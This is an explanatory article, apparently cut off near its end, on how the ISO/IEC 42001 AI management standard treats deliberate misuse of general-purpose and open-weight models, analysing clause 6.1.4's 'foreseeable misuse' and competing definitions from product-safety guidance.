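# Deliberate misuse and open-weight release under ISO/IEC 42001

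## What does ISO/IEC 42001 certify, and how can an open model be misused?

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage artificial intelligence (AI). It sets out the policies, roles and processes that a company, public body or charity needs if it builds, supplies or uses AI. An organisation that follows the standard can ask an outside auditor for a certificate, which covers how the organisation manages its work with AI, not any particular model. People disagree about how relevant the certificate is to the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, especially when the developer has published the model for anyone to download and alter.

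ISO/IEC 42001 is named after the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national bodies. SC 42, the AI subcommittee of their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, prepared the text, according to the foreword to ISO's *Information technology* (2023). The first edition came out in December 2023 and is still current. On 13 March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved the same text, without modification, as a European Standard. National standards bodies from Austria to the United Kingdom had until September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard, according to the European edition of ISO's *Information technology* (2023). The standard is not itself law, and organisations adopt it by choice, although ISO notes that some industries require certification by law or contract.

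### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard. The best-known others are ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. A bakery with an ISO 9001 certificate has shown an auditor how it checks its flour, handles complaints and corrects mistakes, but the certificate does not cover the bread itself.

The AI version works the same way. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), the catalogue page for the standard, describes a way of managing risks and opportunities across a whole organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The method is a cycle called Plan-Do-Check-Act. An organisation first works out its role in each AI system, for example as developer, supplier or customer, and sets the boundaries of its management system. Its leaders adopt an AI policy. Staff write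 down criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, look for risks, and judge how likely and how serious each one is. They also carry out an AI system impact assessment, which documents the system's consequences for individuals, groups and societies. Then they choose controls, which are measures that keep a risk in check or change it, and managers approve the plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls are applied. Monitoring, internal audits and corrections follow, and the cycle starts again.

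Under ISO/IEC 42001, each organisation sets its own risk criteria. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares the standard with its American and European counterparts and finds that it leaves the meaning of "high" or "unacceptable" risk to context, contract or law. Two certified providers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to publish a powerful model.

Independent certification bodies, not ISO, issue certificates, and accreditation bodies can vouch for the certifiers. Accreditation is not compulsory, so a careful reader checks whether a certificate came from an accredited body. ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* explains that certification is possible only against a standard that contains requirements, and ISO lists ISO/IEC 42001 as one of these. According to Dhiman, a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance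 audit each year.

An organisation chooses the scope of its certificate, which can cover the whole company or one part of it. If it covers only a part, the standard treats that part as "the organization" and the people who run it as "top management". In principle, a company could certify the division that operates its customer-service chatbot and leave out the laboratory that trains and publishes models. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI hold accredited certificates covering model development as well as products. Company web pages can be a poor guide to scope. Anthropic, for example, lists its certificate on a help page about its commercial products and sends users of its consumer products to another page, which doesn't establish whether the certificate covers consumer products.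 The certificate itself, available on Anthropic's Trust Center, states the scope.

Even a certificate with a broad scope has a limited meaning. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, write that it attests to a documented, audited process for identifying and treating AI risks, but not that any particular system is "safe, lawful or fair". Their example is an imaginary company whose software reads chest X-rays and orders follow-up tests. The company's certificate would satisfy a distributor who wanted proof of mature governance, but a court could not learn from it whether the software should have ordered the test. Darapaneni and colleagues do see some legal value in a certificate, as evidence of due care in a negligence suit. Bodkin and colleagues similarly write that the audit establishes whether management processes exist, but not how well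 the staff understand what they are building. There is little experience to check these readings against. Accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, and evidence of adoption remains thin, according to *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models.

### Which parts of the text bind

A certified organisation's obligations can depend on a single verb. ISO's drafting rules reserve "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permissions, according to a guide from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), of the German occupational safety and standards commission KAN, interpret "shall" as allowing no deviation. They also warn standards writers that judges and business partners may expect a firm to have known and followed even text that is not a requirement.

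The place of a sentence matters too. Standards writers divide their text into normative parts, which belong to the requirements, and informative parts, which are there to help. In Standards Norway's *Å skrive en standard* (2020), a training course on writing standards, forewords, notes, examples and informative annexes all fall on the informative side. ISO/IEC 42001 divides up like this:

| Part of the standard | Status | What a certified organisation must do with it |
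|---|---|---|
| Clauses 4 to 10 | Requirements | Meet every "shall" |
| Annex A: 38 reference controls under nine objectives | Normative | Compare its own controls with the list and give reasons for what it includes and excludes |
| Annex B: guidance on putting those controls into practice | Normative | Consider the guidance |
| Annex C: possible objectives and sources of risk | Informative | Nothing |
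| Annex D: use in different sectors | Informative | Nothing |
| Notes inside the clauses | Informative | Nothing, though they help in reading the clause |

Annexes A and B are normative, but they give an organisation more discretion than that label suggests. An organisation can omit an Annex A control that its risk assessment shows to be unnecessary, and it can add controls of its own. It lists its controls in a statement of applicability, with the reasons for including or excluding each. Annex B is guidance, which the main text requires an organisation to consider but not necessarily to follow. A sentence about misuse therefore carries more force in a numbered clause than in Annex B, and far more than in Annex C.

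### Hosted models and open weights

A general-purpose model is not built for one application. The same model may draft a contract, explain a chemistry problem and write software. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) describes many benefits of such models and also a risk of adverse events "with profound consequences". It is mainly for developers of the most advanced models, and secondarily for firms that build applications on them. The organisation that develops a model and makes it available is its provider. Anyone who then uses, modifies or builds on the model, including these firms, is a downstream actor. ISO/IEC 42001 lists developing and providing as separate roles, but one company can fill both.

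With hosted access, the model runs on computers that the provider controls. A user sends a request through a website or an app and gets an answer back. The provider receives every request, so it can keep logs, run separate filters on requests and answers, and close accounts. It can also fix or withdraw the model quickly.

An open-weight release publishes a model's weights, also called parameters. These are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model in private. The provider receives no requests, so it cannot log them or close a user's account. Filters that ran beside the model on the provider's servers are not part of the weights, and if the provider publishes them as separate software, users can choose not to run them. The provider can release a safer version, but it cannot delete other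 people's copies or make anyone switch. A licence may forbid criminal use, which helps against an identifiable company but very little against an anonymous individual.

The contrast is not always sharp. A hosted provider sees what people type but not what they do afterwards, and someone who loses one account may open another. Some hosted providers let customers train their own variants of a model on the provider's machines, under its supervision. Many people also use open models through a cloud company, which can monitor its customers and cut them off even though the model's developer cannot. Honest users often want privacy from the provider. A hospital, for example, may prefer to keep patient records on its own computers. Researchers can also study a model far more closely when they have the weights.

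Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a violent crime. Jailbreaking means wording inputs so that a model gives help its developer trained it to refuse, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of examples. Most fine-tuning is innocent. An accountancy firm, for example, might use it to teach a model the vocabulary of tax law. It is malicious when someone uses it to remove a model's refusals or add harmful skills. People can jailbreak both hosted and downloaded models, but someone who has the weights can also fine-tune them without anyone else knowing.

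Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other means available. A model can answer a dangerous question without making anyone more dangerous. If the user could have found the same information in a library in ten minutes, the uplift is close to zero, even if the answer looks alarming. If the model gets a beginner past a mistake that would otherwise have ended the attempt, the uplift may be large. A figure for uplift therefore means little unless we know who the user is and what else they could have used. An expert may gain nothing from a model that helps a novice a great deal, and a newly published model adds less if equally capable ones are already free to download.

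### Three cases

Suppose that a certified provider offers a general-purpose model as a hosted service and also publishes its weights.

A father asks the hosted model how much of a medicine to give his daughter. The model answers wrongly, he trusts the answer without checking it, and his daughter falls ill. He was careless but meant no harm, and he asked an ordinary question of a service meant to answer questions.

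Another customer of the hosted service asks the model for messages that will trick pensioners out of their savings. The model refuses, so he rewords his request until it complies. This jailbreaker intends a crime and has broken the terms of service, but the provider's own machines produced the messages, and the provider has a record of the conversation if it keeps logs.

Somewhere else, a person unknown to the provider downloads the weights, fine-tunes the model at home until it no longer refuses anything, and uses it to help with a crime. The crime might again be fraud, or it might be an attempt to build a weapon.

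Providers can easily plan for careless users, but jailbreakers and strangers who misuse published weights are harder to account for. ISO/IEC 42001 has an organisation determine its risks according to, among other things, the "intended use" of an AI system, which is the use its maker designed it for, as shown in the information supplied with it. No honest provider designs a model for fraud or attacks, so a provider that considered only intended use could treat both kinds of criminal as somebody else's problem. The intended use of a general-purpose model is also hard to define. Yet the standard also requires the impact assessment to cover "foreseeable misuse", which it does not define. Does that oblige a certified provider to consider people who set out to do harm, and what remains of the duty once it has published the weights and can no longer see who is using them?

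## What does the standard's text say about misuse?

The word "misuse" appears only once in the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 (clauses 4 to 10), in clause 6.1.4 on the AI system impact assessment. The other planning clauses concern what an organisation intends its systems to do and what might keep it from its own goals. The clauses refer to one another, and reading them in sequence makes it easier to see how much of a provider's duty depends on that one mention, although ISO notes that the order of the requirements reflects neither their importance nor the order of the work.

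### Purpose, context and intended use

Under clause 4.1, an organisation "shall consider the intended purpose of the AI systems" that it develops, provides or uses. It must also determine its roles and the external and internal issues that affect its management system. Under a note to the clause, an organisation's roles can determine how far the requirements and controls apply to it. A company that publishes models but runs no service could cite that note to argue that some controls barely apply to it.

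Clause 4.1 does not mention people who use a system against its purpose, but its note lists legal requirements, "including prohibited uses of AI", among its examples of external issues. A provider in a country that bans certain uses therefore has a reason to ask whether its customers might attempt them.

Misuse can also come under clause 4.2, which covers interested parties. ISO defines an interested party as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, is affected by it, or believes they are. That definition fits both a fraudster who uses a chatbot and the pensioners who lose their savings to the fraud. The organisation must determine which parties are relevant to its management system, what those parties require, and which of their requirements it will address. A bank that wants protection from scams, or a government that wants safeguards against help with weapons, can therefore raise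 misuse as a requirement. Unless the law decides the matter, the provider chooses which of these requirements to address.

Under clause 6.1.1, an organisation determines its risks partly to "prevent or reduce undesired effects", and a crime committed with a company's chatbot is surely an undesired effect. But the organisation is to determine these risks "according to" the system's domain and application context, "the intended use", and the external and internal context from clause 4.1.

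That list can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, the organisation starts from the intended use and asks what could go wrong with it. This would cover the father who trusts a wrong answer about his daughter's medicine, because he used the service as its maker designed it, but not the fraudster. On the broad reading, "according to" means "in the light of", and the application context of a public chatbot includes people who will try to abuse it. The broad reading fits the clause's purpose better, since an organisation can hardly reduce undesired effects that it has declined to look for, but no sentence in clause 6.1.1 rules out the narrow one.

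The definitions don't settle it either. Clause 3 defines 26 terms, including "risk", "control" and "interested party", but not "intended purpose", "intended use" or "misuse". It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. A note to clause 6.1.1 leaves each organisation to adopt a view of risk that suits its context, and allows it to borrow a definition from the sector where its system is used.

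### Risks to the organisation's own objectives

Clause 6.1.2 requires the organisation to have a risk assessment process that "identifies risks that aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". (A risk can "aid" an objective because ISO's definition of risk includes unexpected good outcomes.) The organisation sets these objectives itself. Clause 6.2 requires them to be consistent with its AI policy, to be measurable where practicable, and to take applicable requirements into account, but it does not require any objective about crimes committed by outsiders.

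For open models, this means that the provider's choice of objectives can determine whether misuse counts as a risk. A provider might aim for accurate answers, equal quality across languages, and a service that is almost never down. A stranger who runs an altered copy of the model at home, for whatever purpose, does not prevent the provider from achieving any of these objectives. If the provider adds the objective that its models should give no material help to fraudsters or weapon-makers, the same stranger becomes a risk to its objectives.

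Once the organisation has identified a risk, it must assess the potential consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies, and "where applicable, the realistic likelihood" that the risk will materialise. It then sets a level for each risk, compares the level with its risk criteria and decides which risks to treat first. Clause 6.1.2 therefore uses harm to society to measure risks that the organisation has already identified largely by reference to its own goals.

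ISO does not supply a scale or a formula. Suppose a provider scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiplies the two, and treats every risk that scores 6 or more. It rates wrong medical answers as likely (4) and moderately serious (3), for a score of 12. It rates help with a biological attack as very unlikely (1) and most serious (5), for a score of 5, which is below the threshold for treatment. Another provider might treat every catastrophic risk, however improbable, and neither method clearly breaches clause 6.1.2.

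The clause does put some limits on method. Repeated assessments must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", so a provider cannot quietly change its scale before a launch. A critic might also use the word "valid" to object that a method that ranks a mass-casualty attack below a wrong dosage does not measure risk very well.

### The clause that names misuse

Under Clause 6.1.4, the impact assessment "shall determine the potential consequences" of an AI system's "deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse" for individuals, groups and societies. This is a requirement, so a provider that assesses only its system's intended use meets only part of it.

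Clause 6.1.4 does not have the filters in clause 6.1.2. It covers the "potential" consequences of any foreseeable misuse, without reference to the organisation's objectives or to likelihood. A provider that can foresee a rare but terrible misuse therefore has to determine how it would affect people, even if the provider later gives it a low score. Clause 6.1.4 also leaves out consequences for the organisation itself, which clause 6.1.2 includes.

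The clause does not specify who misuses the system or why. It neither limits misuse to careless users nor expressly includes criminals, so its scope is disputed.

The organisation must also define a process for assessing consequences that can result from the "development, provision or use" of AI systems, so the duty covers a company that only supplies a system to others. The assessment must take account of the technical and societal context in which the system is deployed and of the applicable jurisdictions. The organisation must document the result, but ISO provides only that it "can" make the result available, where appropriate, to interested parties that the organisation itself defines.

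The last duty connects the two assessments. The organisation "shall consider the results" of the impact assessment in its risk assessment. If a provider's impact assessment describes how criminals might use its model, the people who assess risk must at least consider that description.

The standard arguably requires more than that a provider "consider" its findings. In clause 3, ISO defines an AI system impact assessment as a formal, documented process by which an organisation has its impacts "identified, evaluated and addressed". An assessment that identified a misuse and went no further would not seem to meet that definition. But a definition does not normally impose a duty, and the duties in clause 6.1.4 are to determine, document and consider. Read together, the two passages probably mean that a provider must deal with its findings in some reasoned way, which can include deciding to do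 nothing more.

### From a finding to an accepted risk

Suppose a provider's impact assessment finds that jailbreakers could get its hosted model to write scam messages aimed at pensioners. The finding then goes through a fixed series of steps in the management system, but the process can end at several points without breaching the standard.

| Stage | What the organisation must do | How a misuse finding can end there |
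|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (6.1.4) | Determine and document the consequences of foreseeable misuse | The organisation judges the misuse unforeseeable |
| Identifying risks (6.1.2) | Consider the result of the impact assessment | It concludes, after considering the result, that the misuse does not bear on its AI objectives |
| Analysing and evaluating risks (6.1.2) | Set a level of risk and compare it with the risk criteria | The level falls in the acceptable range |
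| Treating risks (6.1.3) | Select treatment options and determine the necessary controls | It chooses to keep the risk, or finds that no further control is necessary |
| Approval (6.1.3) | Get management's approval for the plan and for the residual risk | Managers accept what remains |

If the fraud finding reaches treatment, the provider has to choose a response. ISO does not list the options, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does in its voluntary framework for AI risk. NIST's options include mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting a risk. A NIST table that matches the framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 pairs these responses with clauses 6.1.1 to 6.1.4. For a model that could help fraudsters, mitigation might mean a filter on scam messages, and avoidance might mean keeping the weights private. Clause 6.1.3 does not require a provider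 to prefer one to the other.

The provider then determines which controls it needs, checks them against Annex A, and considers whether it needs others. The last step is important for misuse because the annex contains very little specific to hostile users.

The statement of applicability comes next. In it, an organization can justify leaving out a control by citing a low score from the earlier stage or the absence of any outside rule that requires the control.

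In a note to the definition of the statement of applicability, ISO writes that all identified risks, and the controls established to address them, "shall be reflected" in the statement. If the provider has identified scams against pensioners as a risk and accepted it, the risk should still appear there. The force of a note to a definition is open to argument, but this one gives an auditor good reason to ask why an identified risk is missing.

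The final step is approval by the "designated management". Clause 6.1.3 sets no upper limit on the residual risk that managers may accept and does not require anyone outside the organisation to agree. It does make somebody responsible, because a provider can tolerate a known misuse only if a manager with the authority to accept it does so, and the organisation has to keep records of the process.

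The standard gives a provider wide discretion to decide that fraud needs no filter, but much less discretion to leave a broken filter in place once it has chosen one as a treatment. Clause 8.3 requires the provider to implement its treatment plan and verify that the plan is effective. If a filter against scam messages does not work, the provider must review the treatment and update the plan. Clause 8.1 also requires it to monitor its operational controls and consider corrective action when they do not produce the intended results.

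### When an organisation must assess again

A provider must assess a model more than once. Clause 8.2 requires risk assessments "at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed or occur". Clause 8.4 has nearly the same wording for impact assessments, but refers to changes that "are proposed to occur". ISO does not specify how long the intervals should be or define "significant".

The small difference in wording between clauses 8.2 and 8.4 could matter. Suppose somebody publishes a simple tool that stops a family of open models from refusing requests. The change occurred without anyone at the provider proposing it, and it affects what strangers can do with the models. Read literally, clause 8.2 calls for a new risk assessment, while clause 8.4 does not call for a new impact assessment until the next planned date. This may just be loose drafting. A careful provider would repeat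 both, because the risk assessment has to consider the results of the impact assessment, and out-of-date results would be little use.

The case is clearer when a provider decides to publish the weights of a model it has so far only hosted. The provider is proposing the change itself, and the change affects who can use the model, what they can do to it and whether the provider can see them. Such a change is almost certainly significant, so the provider would need to carry out an impact assessment that covers foreseeable misuse of the downloaded model. It could not simply reuse the assessment it wrote for the hosted service.

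Annex B.5.2 gives some guidance on when to assess. It mentions how critical the system's purpose and context are, how complex and automated the technology is, how sensitive the data are, and any significant changes to these. The list is open-ended, but none of its examples concerns a model's dangerous abilities or how many people can obtain it.

### Assessment and documentation in Annexes A and B

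Annex A repeats and extends the duty to assess impacts. Control A.5.2 calls for an assessment process, A.5.3 for documented results that the organisation keeps for a defined period, A.5.4 for an assessment of effects on individuals and groups, and A.5.5 for an assessment of effects on societies. Controls A.5.4 and A.5.5 cover the system's whole life cycle. A.5.5 suits harms such as a wave of automated fraud, which may do limited damage to each victim but a lot overall. None of the four controls contains the word "misuse". An organisation with a good reason for excluding the A.5 controls would still be bound by clause 6.1.4, which has no exceptions.

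In its guidance on the assessment process (B.5.2), ISO recommends that an organisation assess potential impacts "based on the intended purpose and use of these systems", but does not repeat clause 6.1.4's wording on misuse. A team that worked from this passage alone could easily assess only normal use and think it had finished. However, the passage is only guidance and cannot narrow a requirement in clause 6.1.4.

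The guidance on documentation, B.5.3, also covers misuse. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, paraphrases the recommended contents in *What Is ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.5* as the intended use, any foreseeable misuse, positive and negative impacts, measures against potential failures, the demographic groups affected and the system's complexity. It says control A.5.3 "mandates" these contents, but that overstates the control, which requires only that the organisation document its results and keep them for a defined period. Under B.1, organisations also need not justify in the statement of applicability which guidance they follow. Leaving misuse out of the document would still be a mistake, because clause 6.1.4 requires the organisation to determine the consequences of foreseeable misuse and document the result.

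ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42005, is a newer guide to carrying out these assessments and covers the subject at greater length. It has a subsection on "AI system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse" and an annex on using the guide with ISO/IEC 42001. The word "reasonably" does not appear in clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001. A certified organisation may find the guide useful but need not follow it, since the only other document ISO/IEC 42001 lists as essential to its requirements is ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terminology.

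### The system's life cycle, users and incidents

The controls in A.6.2 cover a system from its specification to its operation. An organisation documents requirements for a new system, defines measures for checking it, draws up a deployment plan and ensures that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". The organisation chooses those requirements, so a provider could include tests against jailbreaking in its checks and make passing them a condition of release, or it could write a plan that mentions only speed and accuracy.

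After deployment, A.6.2.6 calls for the organisation to define what ongoing operation needs, and suggests monitoring, repairs, updates and support as a minimum. Under A.6.2.8, the organisation decides when to keep event logs, but must at least keep them while the system is in use. These controls are easy to apply to a hosted service but harder to apply to a downloaded copy, which runs where the provider cannot log anything.

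An organisation can also learn of misuse through complaints. Control A.8.3 requires it to give interested parties a way to report adverse impacts. A pensioner who lost money to a scam could use this even if she had never used the model. Control A.8.4 requires a plan for communicating incidents "to users of the AI system". In a case of deliberate misuse, those users include the person responsible, and the people who most need a warning, such as the pensioner, may not be among them. The provider can still warn them, and A.8.5 requires it to document its obligations to report information to interested parties more generally.

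Control A.3.3 calls for a process through which staff can report concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system. The guidance recommends options for confidential or anonymous reports, qualified people with the power to investigate, and protection from reprisals. An engineer who believed her employer was about to publish a dangerous model could use this process, although neither the control nor the guidance mentions such a case.

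No control in Annex A deals specifically with security against attackers. In its comparison table, NIST matches its own item on the security and resilience of AI systems to seven places in Annex B, which cover topics including roles, the overlap with other company policies, the impact assessment process and data for development. A company can build a serious security programme from these provisions, particularly if it also follows ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, but it has to supply much of the substance itself.

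NIST's framework includes an item on documenting residual risks to "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users". NIST matches this item to guidance on assessment records, technical documentation and information for users. The match does not include Clause 6.1.3, under which managers accept residual risk. ISO/IEC 42001 requires managers to know about that risk, but no clause expressly requires a provider to tell downstream actors about it.

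### Does A.9 cover what strangers do?

Control A.9.4 could be read as a broad duty to stop misuse. It requires that the organisation "shall ensure that the AI system is used according to the intended uses" and its accompanying documentation, but does not specify whose use it covers. If it covered every user, a provider would have to guarantee that nobody ever used its model for fraud. No provider of a popular model could guarantee that, let alone one that publishes its weights.

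ISO gives the objective of A.9 as ensuring that "the organization uses AI systems responsibly and per organizational policies", which suggests a much smaller duty. On this reading, a hospital that bought software for sorting appointments must make sure its staff do not use it to diagnose patients. The other controls in the group, on processes and objectives for responsible use, are consistent with this reading. A.9 is better read as governing the organisation's own use, and it adds little to a provider's duties concerning strangers. However, a hosted provider runs its own system and might reasonably apply A.9.4 to its customers' conduct too, through terms of service and account checks.

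The controls in A.10 aim to ensure that the organisation "remains accountable" and that risks are "appropriately apportioned" when third parties take part at any stage of the life cycle. Control A.10.2 requires the organisation to ensure that responsibilities are allocated between itself and its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties. A provider can do this by contract with a company that builds a product on its model, but it cannot negotiate with an anonymous downloader, and a fraudster would not honour an agreement.

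The rest of A.10 has even less to do with misuse. Control A.10.3 concerns what the organisation obtains from its suppliers. A.10.4 requires the organisation to ensure that its responsible approach considers its customers' "expectations and needs". This requirement is written for customers whose needs are worth meeting, and it has no equivalent for customers who mean harm.

### Risk sources in Annex C

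Annex C is informative, so an organisation may ignore it, but it suggests which dangers the drafters wanted readers to consider. The contents list in the Australian edition, Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), has seven headings for sources of risk: complexity of environment, lack of transparency and explainability, level of automation, sources related to machine learning, hardware issues, life cycle issues, and technology readiness. These headings describe a system, its surroundings or its stage of development, and none mentions malicious actors, criminals or misuse.

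A provider could fit an attacker under one of the headings in Annex C, perhaps as part of a complex environment. The annex also lists safety and security among eleven objectives an organisation might adopt. Adopting them would have a practical effect, because risks in clause 6.1.2 depend on the organisation's objectives. If a provider adopted safety as an objective, and understood it to include the safety of people who never use the model, it would struggle to argue that a weapon built with the model's help was irrelevant. Annex C does not require a provider to adopt that objective or to interpret it so broadly.

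### Has the text changed since 2023?

The European adoption of 2026 changed none of this. It added a foreword but no definition of foreseeable misuse. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text without deviations in 2024, so certified providers in France and India work from the same clause 6.1.4.

ISO's catalogue still listed the first edition in July 2026, and a revision would not change the requirements until ISO published it.

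### What the wording requires and what it leaves out

As written, the standard requires a certified provider to determine how foreseeable misuse of its AI systems could affect people and societies. The provider must document the result, consider it when assessing risk, and get management to accept any AI risk that remains after treatment. It must repeat the assessment at planned intervals and before significant changes. Refusing to consider misuse at all would breach clause 6.1.4, but a provider that assessed misuse and gave its reasons for publishing the weights anyway might not breach the standard.

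The requirements and the Annex A controls never mention fine-tuning, jailbreaking, model weights, open release or weapons. They always refer to the "AI system" and never use the word "model" for an AI model. These omissions are not exemptions. ISO wrote the requirements for organisations of every size and type, and the clauses rarely name a particular danger. (An exception is climate change, which clause 4.1 requires every organisation to consider as a possible issue.) The text does not mention chatbot fraud, help with a weapon or a wrong dose of medicine, but the general words of clause 6.1.4 can cover all three. The clause plainly covers the father's trust in a wrong answer about a dose, because that arises from intended use. It covers the fraudster and the weapon-maker only if "foreseeable misuse" includes deliberate misuse.

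## Does "foreseeable misuse" include deliberate crime?

ISO/IEC 42001 does not define "foreseeable misuse", so a reader can take the term in clause 6.1.4 to mean carelessness or crime. People who design kitchen appliances usually use "misuse" to mean a careless act, such as poking a fork into a toaster, while people who study the dangers of AI usually mean a crime. For example, NIST's draft guideline AI 800-1 says that misuse of foundation models, a term that largely overlaps with general-purpose models, includes developing chemical or biological weapons, attacking computer systems and producing sexual images of children.

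On a narrow reading, "foreseeable misuse" covers mistakes, shortcuts and other unauthorised uses by people who act lawfully and in good faith, so a provider could leave criminals out of its impact assessment. A wider reading includes any use that the provider can anticipate but did not intend, whatever the user's motive. The narrow reading is based mainly on product safety guidance, and the wide one mainly on the wording and purpose of ISO/IEC 42001.

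### Misuse in product safety

ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), advises standards committees on how to deal with safety. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use in a way the supplier did not intend, "but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour". According to a note to the definition, this includes the behaviour of all types of users, such as elderly people, children and people with disabilities.

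The term comes from a five-step procedure for reducing risk. An assessor identifies the likely users of a product and the other people it affects, then its intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. The assessor then looks for hazards at each stage of the product's life, estimates and evaluates the risk, and reduces it until it is tolerable. For example, some people will stand on the top step of a stepladder to change a light bulb, and the maker has to allow for them even though it may not intend that use. ISO/IEC concedes that many suppliers will feel such customers are using the product wrongly, but still recommends that designers consider "predictable, known human behaviour".

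This approach assumes a user who wants the product to work and hurts someone by accident. Guide 51 directs standards writers to uses that are predictable from the "collective experience of the end user population". That experience is a sensible source for ordinary behaviour, such as how people climb ladders, but seems less suited to deliberate crimes such as murder. Still, nothing in the definition excludes criminals, so anyone who wants to exclude them has to infer it from the examples and the general tone.

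The European standards body CEN and its counterpart for electrical engineering, CENELEC, explicitly exclude deliberate crime. Their short guide to terms such as "intended use" and "misuse", *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), describes reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the manufacturer's instructions but results from "lawful and readily predictable human behavior". The departure can be deliberate, as long as the user acts in good faith and intends nothing unlawful.

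CEN and CENELEC call all other misuse "abuse", which includes uses that the manufacturer could not reasonably anticipate and uses that the user knows are unlawful. A crime therefore counts as abuse even if it is easy to predict. Under the guide, manufacturers and standards writers need not consider abuse, except in some areas, such as security.

A rule like this makes sense because it keeps attention on dangers that a designer can do something about. A knife-maker can foresee that somebody will stab a person with one of its knives, but it cannot make a knife that cuts beef but not people, and the attacker is legally responsible. If every foreseeable crime counted, the makers of almost every useful object would have to cover crime in their assessments, but those assessments would be no better at identifying hazards such as knife handles that slip when wet.

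### The draft definition for AI

The narrow reading also has support from SC 42, the subcommittee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001 and later prepared ISO/IEC 42005, the guide to AI system impact assessments. In the guide's final draft of January 2025, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), the definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse begins like the one in Guide 51 but ends by requiring that the misuse can result from the "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". Intended users are the groups of people, or the information systems, that the designers had in mind.

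The draft's definition is narrower than Guide 51's. Suppose a bank builds a chatbot for its staff, and a thief gets in with a stolen password. The thief is not an intended user, so what he does with the chatbot is not reasonably foreseeable misuse under the draft, however predictable the theft was. CEN and CENELEC would also exclude him, but because he is breaking the law. The draft does not mention lawfulness or good faith.

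The definition is good evidence of how AI standards writers were thinking in January 2025, but the draft carries a warning that it is not an International Standard and may change without notice. The notes under the definition also don't fully match it. The first still refers to "all types of users", as in Guide 51. Another lists the drafters' changes to the Guide 51 definition, such as replacing "supplier" with "AI system developer or provider", but omits the change to "intended users", which is by far the most important. The drafters may have meant to narrow the term, or they may not have noticed how much they were narrowing it.

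The draft has other categories for uses that this definition leaves out. An "unintended use" is a "use for which an AI system is not designed", regardless of who the user is or whether anyone could have predicted it. That covers both the bank's thief and a clerk who plays chess against the chatbot. A "restricted use" is constrained by laws, company policies or contracts, and a "sensitive use" can have a significant adverse impact on people. A fraud committed with a chatbot would usually fall into all three categories.

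ISO/IEC kept the definition of unintended use word for word in the edition published in May 2025. The contents list also shows that the guide covers unintended uses and foreseeable misuse in separate subsections. A provider that followed the guide could therefore record fraud as an unintended use without calling it foreseeable misuse.

This may give the narrow reading some support, because if "misuse" covered every bad use, the drafters would have had little need for a separate term for uses outside the design. But the two terms are not cleanly separate. According to another note in the draft, people concerned with consumer safety increasingly treat "unintended use" as a synonym for "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

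### How much authority do these documents have?

None of the three documents can settle what clause 6.1.4 means. Guide 51 is for people who draft standards, although ISO/IEC says others can use its principles. ISO/IEC 42001 did not adopt Guide 51's definition, so that definition does not control the meaning of clause 6.1.4.

CEN and CENELEC wrote that their guide was not "intended to be used as a mandatory guide" and that it offered common understandings, since industries define the terms differently. They left each committee to decide whether its standard should cover reasonably foreseeable misuse at all, and recommended that committees consider setting their own definitions where relevant. They also suggested that the guide might be useful for a future revision of Guide 51, so the requirement of lawfulness was a proposal for ISO and IEC to consider rather than a summary of what they had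 already agreed.

ISO/IEC 42005 is closer to the subject, but it came out 17 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so it is weak evidence of what the national bodies thought they were approving in 2023. It is a guidance document, and its definitions apply "for the purposes of this document". At least one of them differs from its counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42001 defines an impact assessment as a process that has to address impacts, while ISO/IEC 42005 defines it as one that only considers them. Few people would argue that ISO/IEC 42005 has weakened the definition in ISO/IEC 42001, and it is no easier to argue that it has narrowed the meaning of misuse.

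### What supports the wide reading?

Clause 6.1.4 has no exception for unlawful or malicious use. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't define "misuse", and readers normally give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, which includes using a chatbot to swindle pensioners. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for makers of medical devices, noted in March 2025 that many people take misuse to mean acting with bad intentions. It added, correctly, that this doesn't fit the definitions in medical-device standards, but ISO/IEC 42001 has no conflicting definition.

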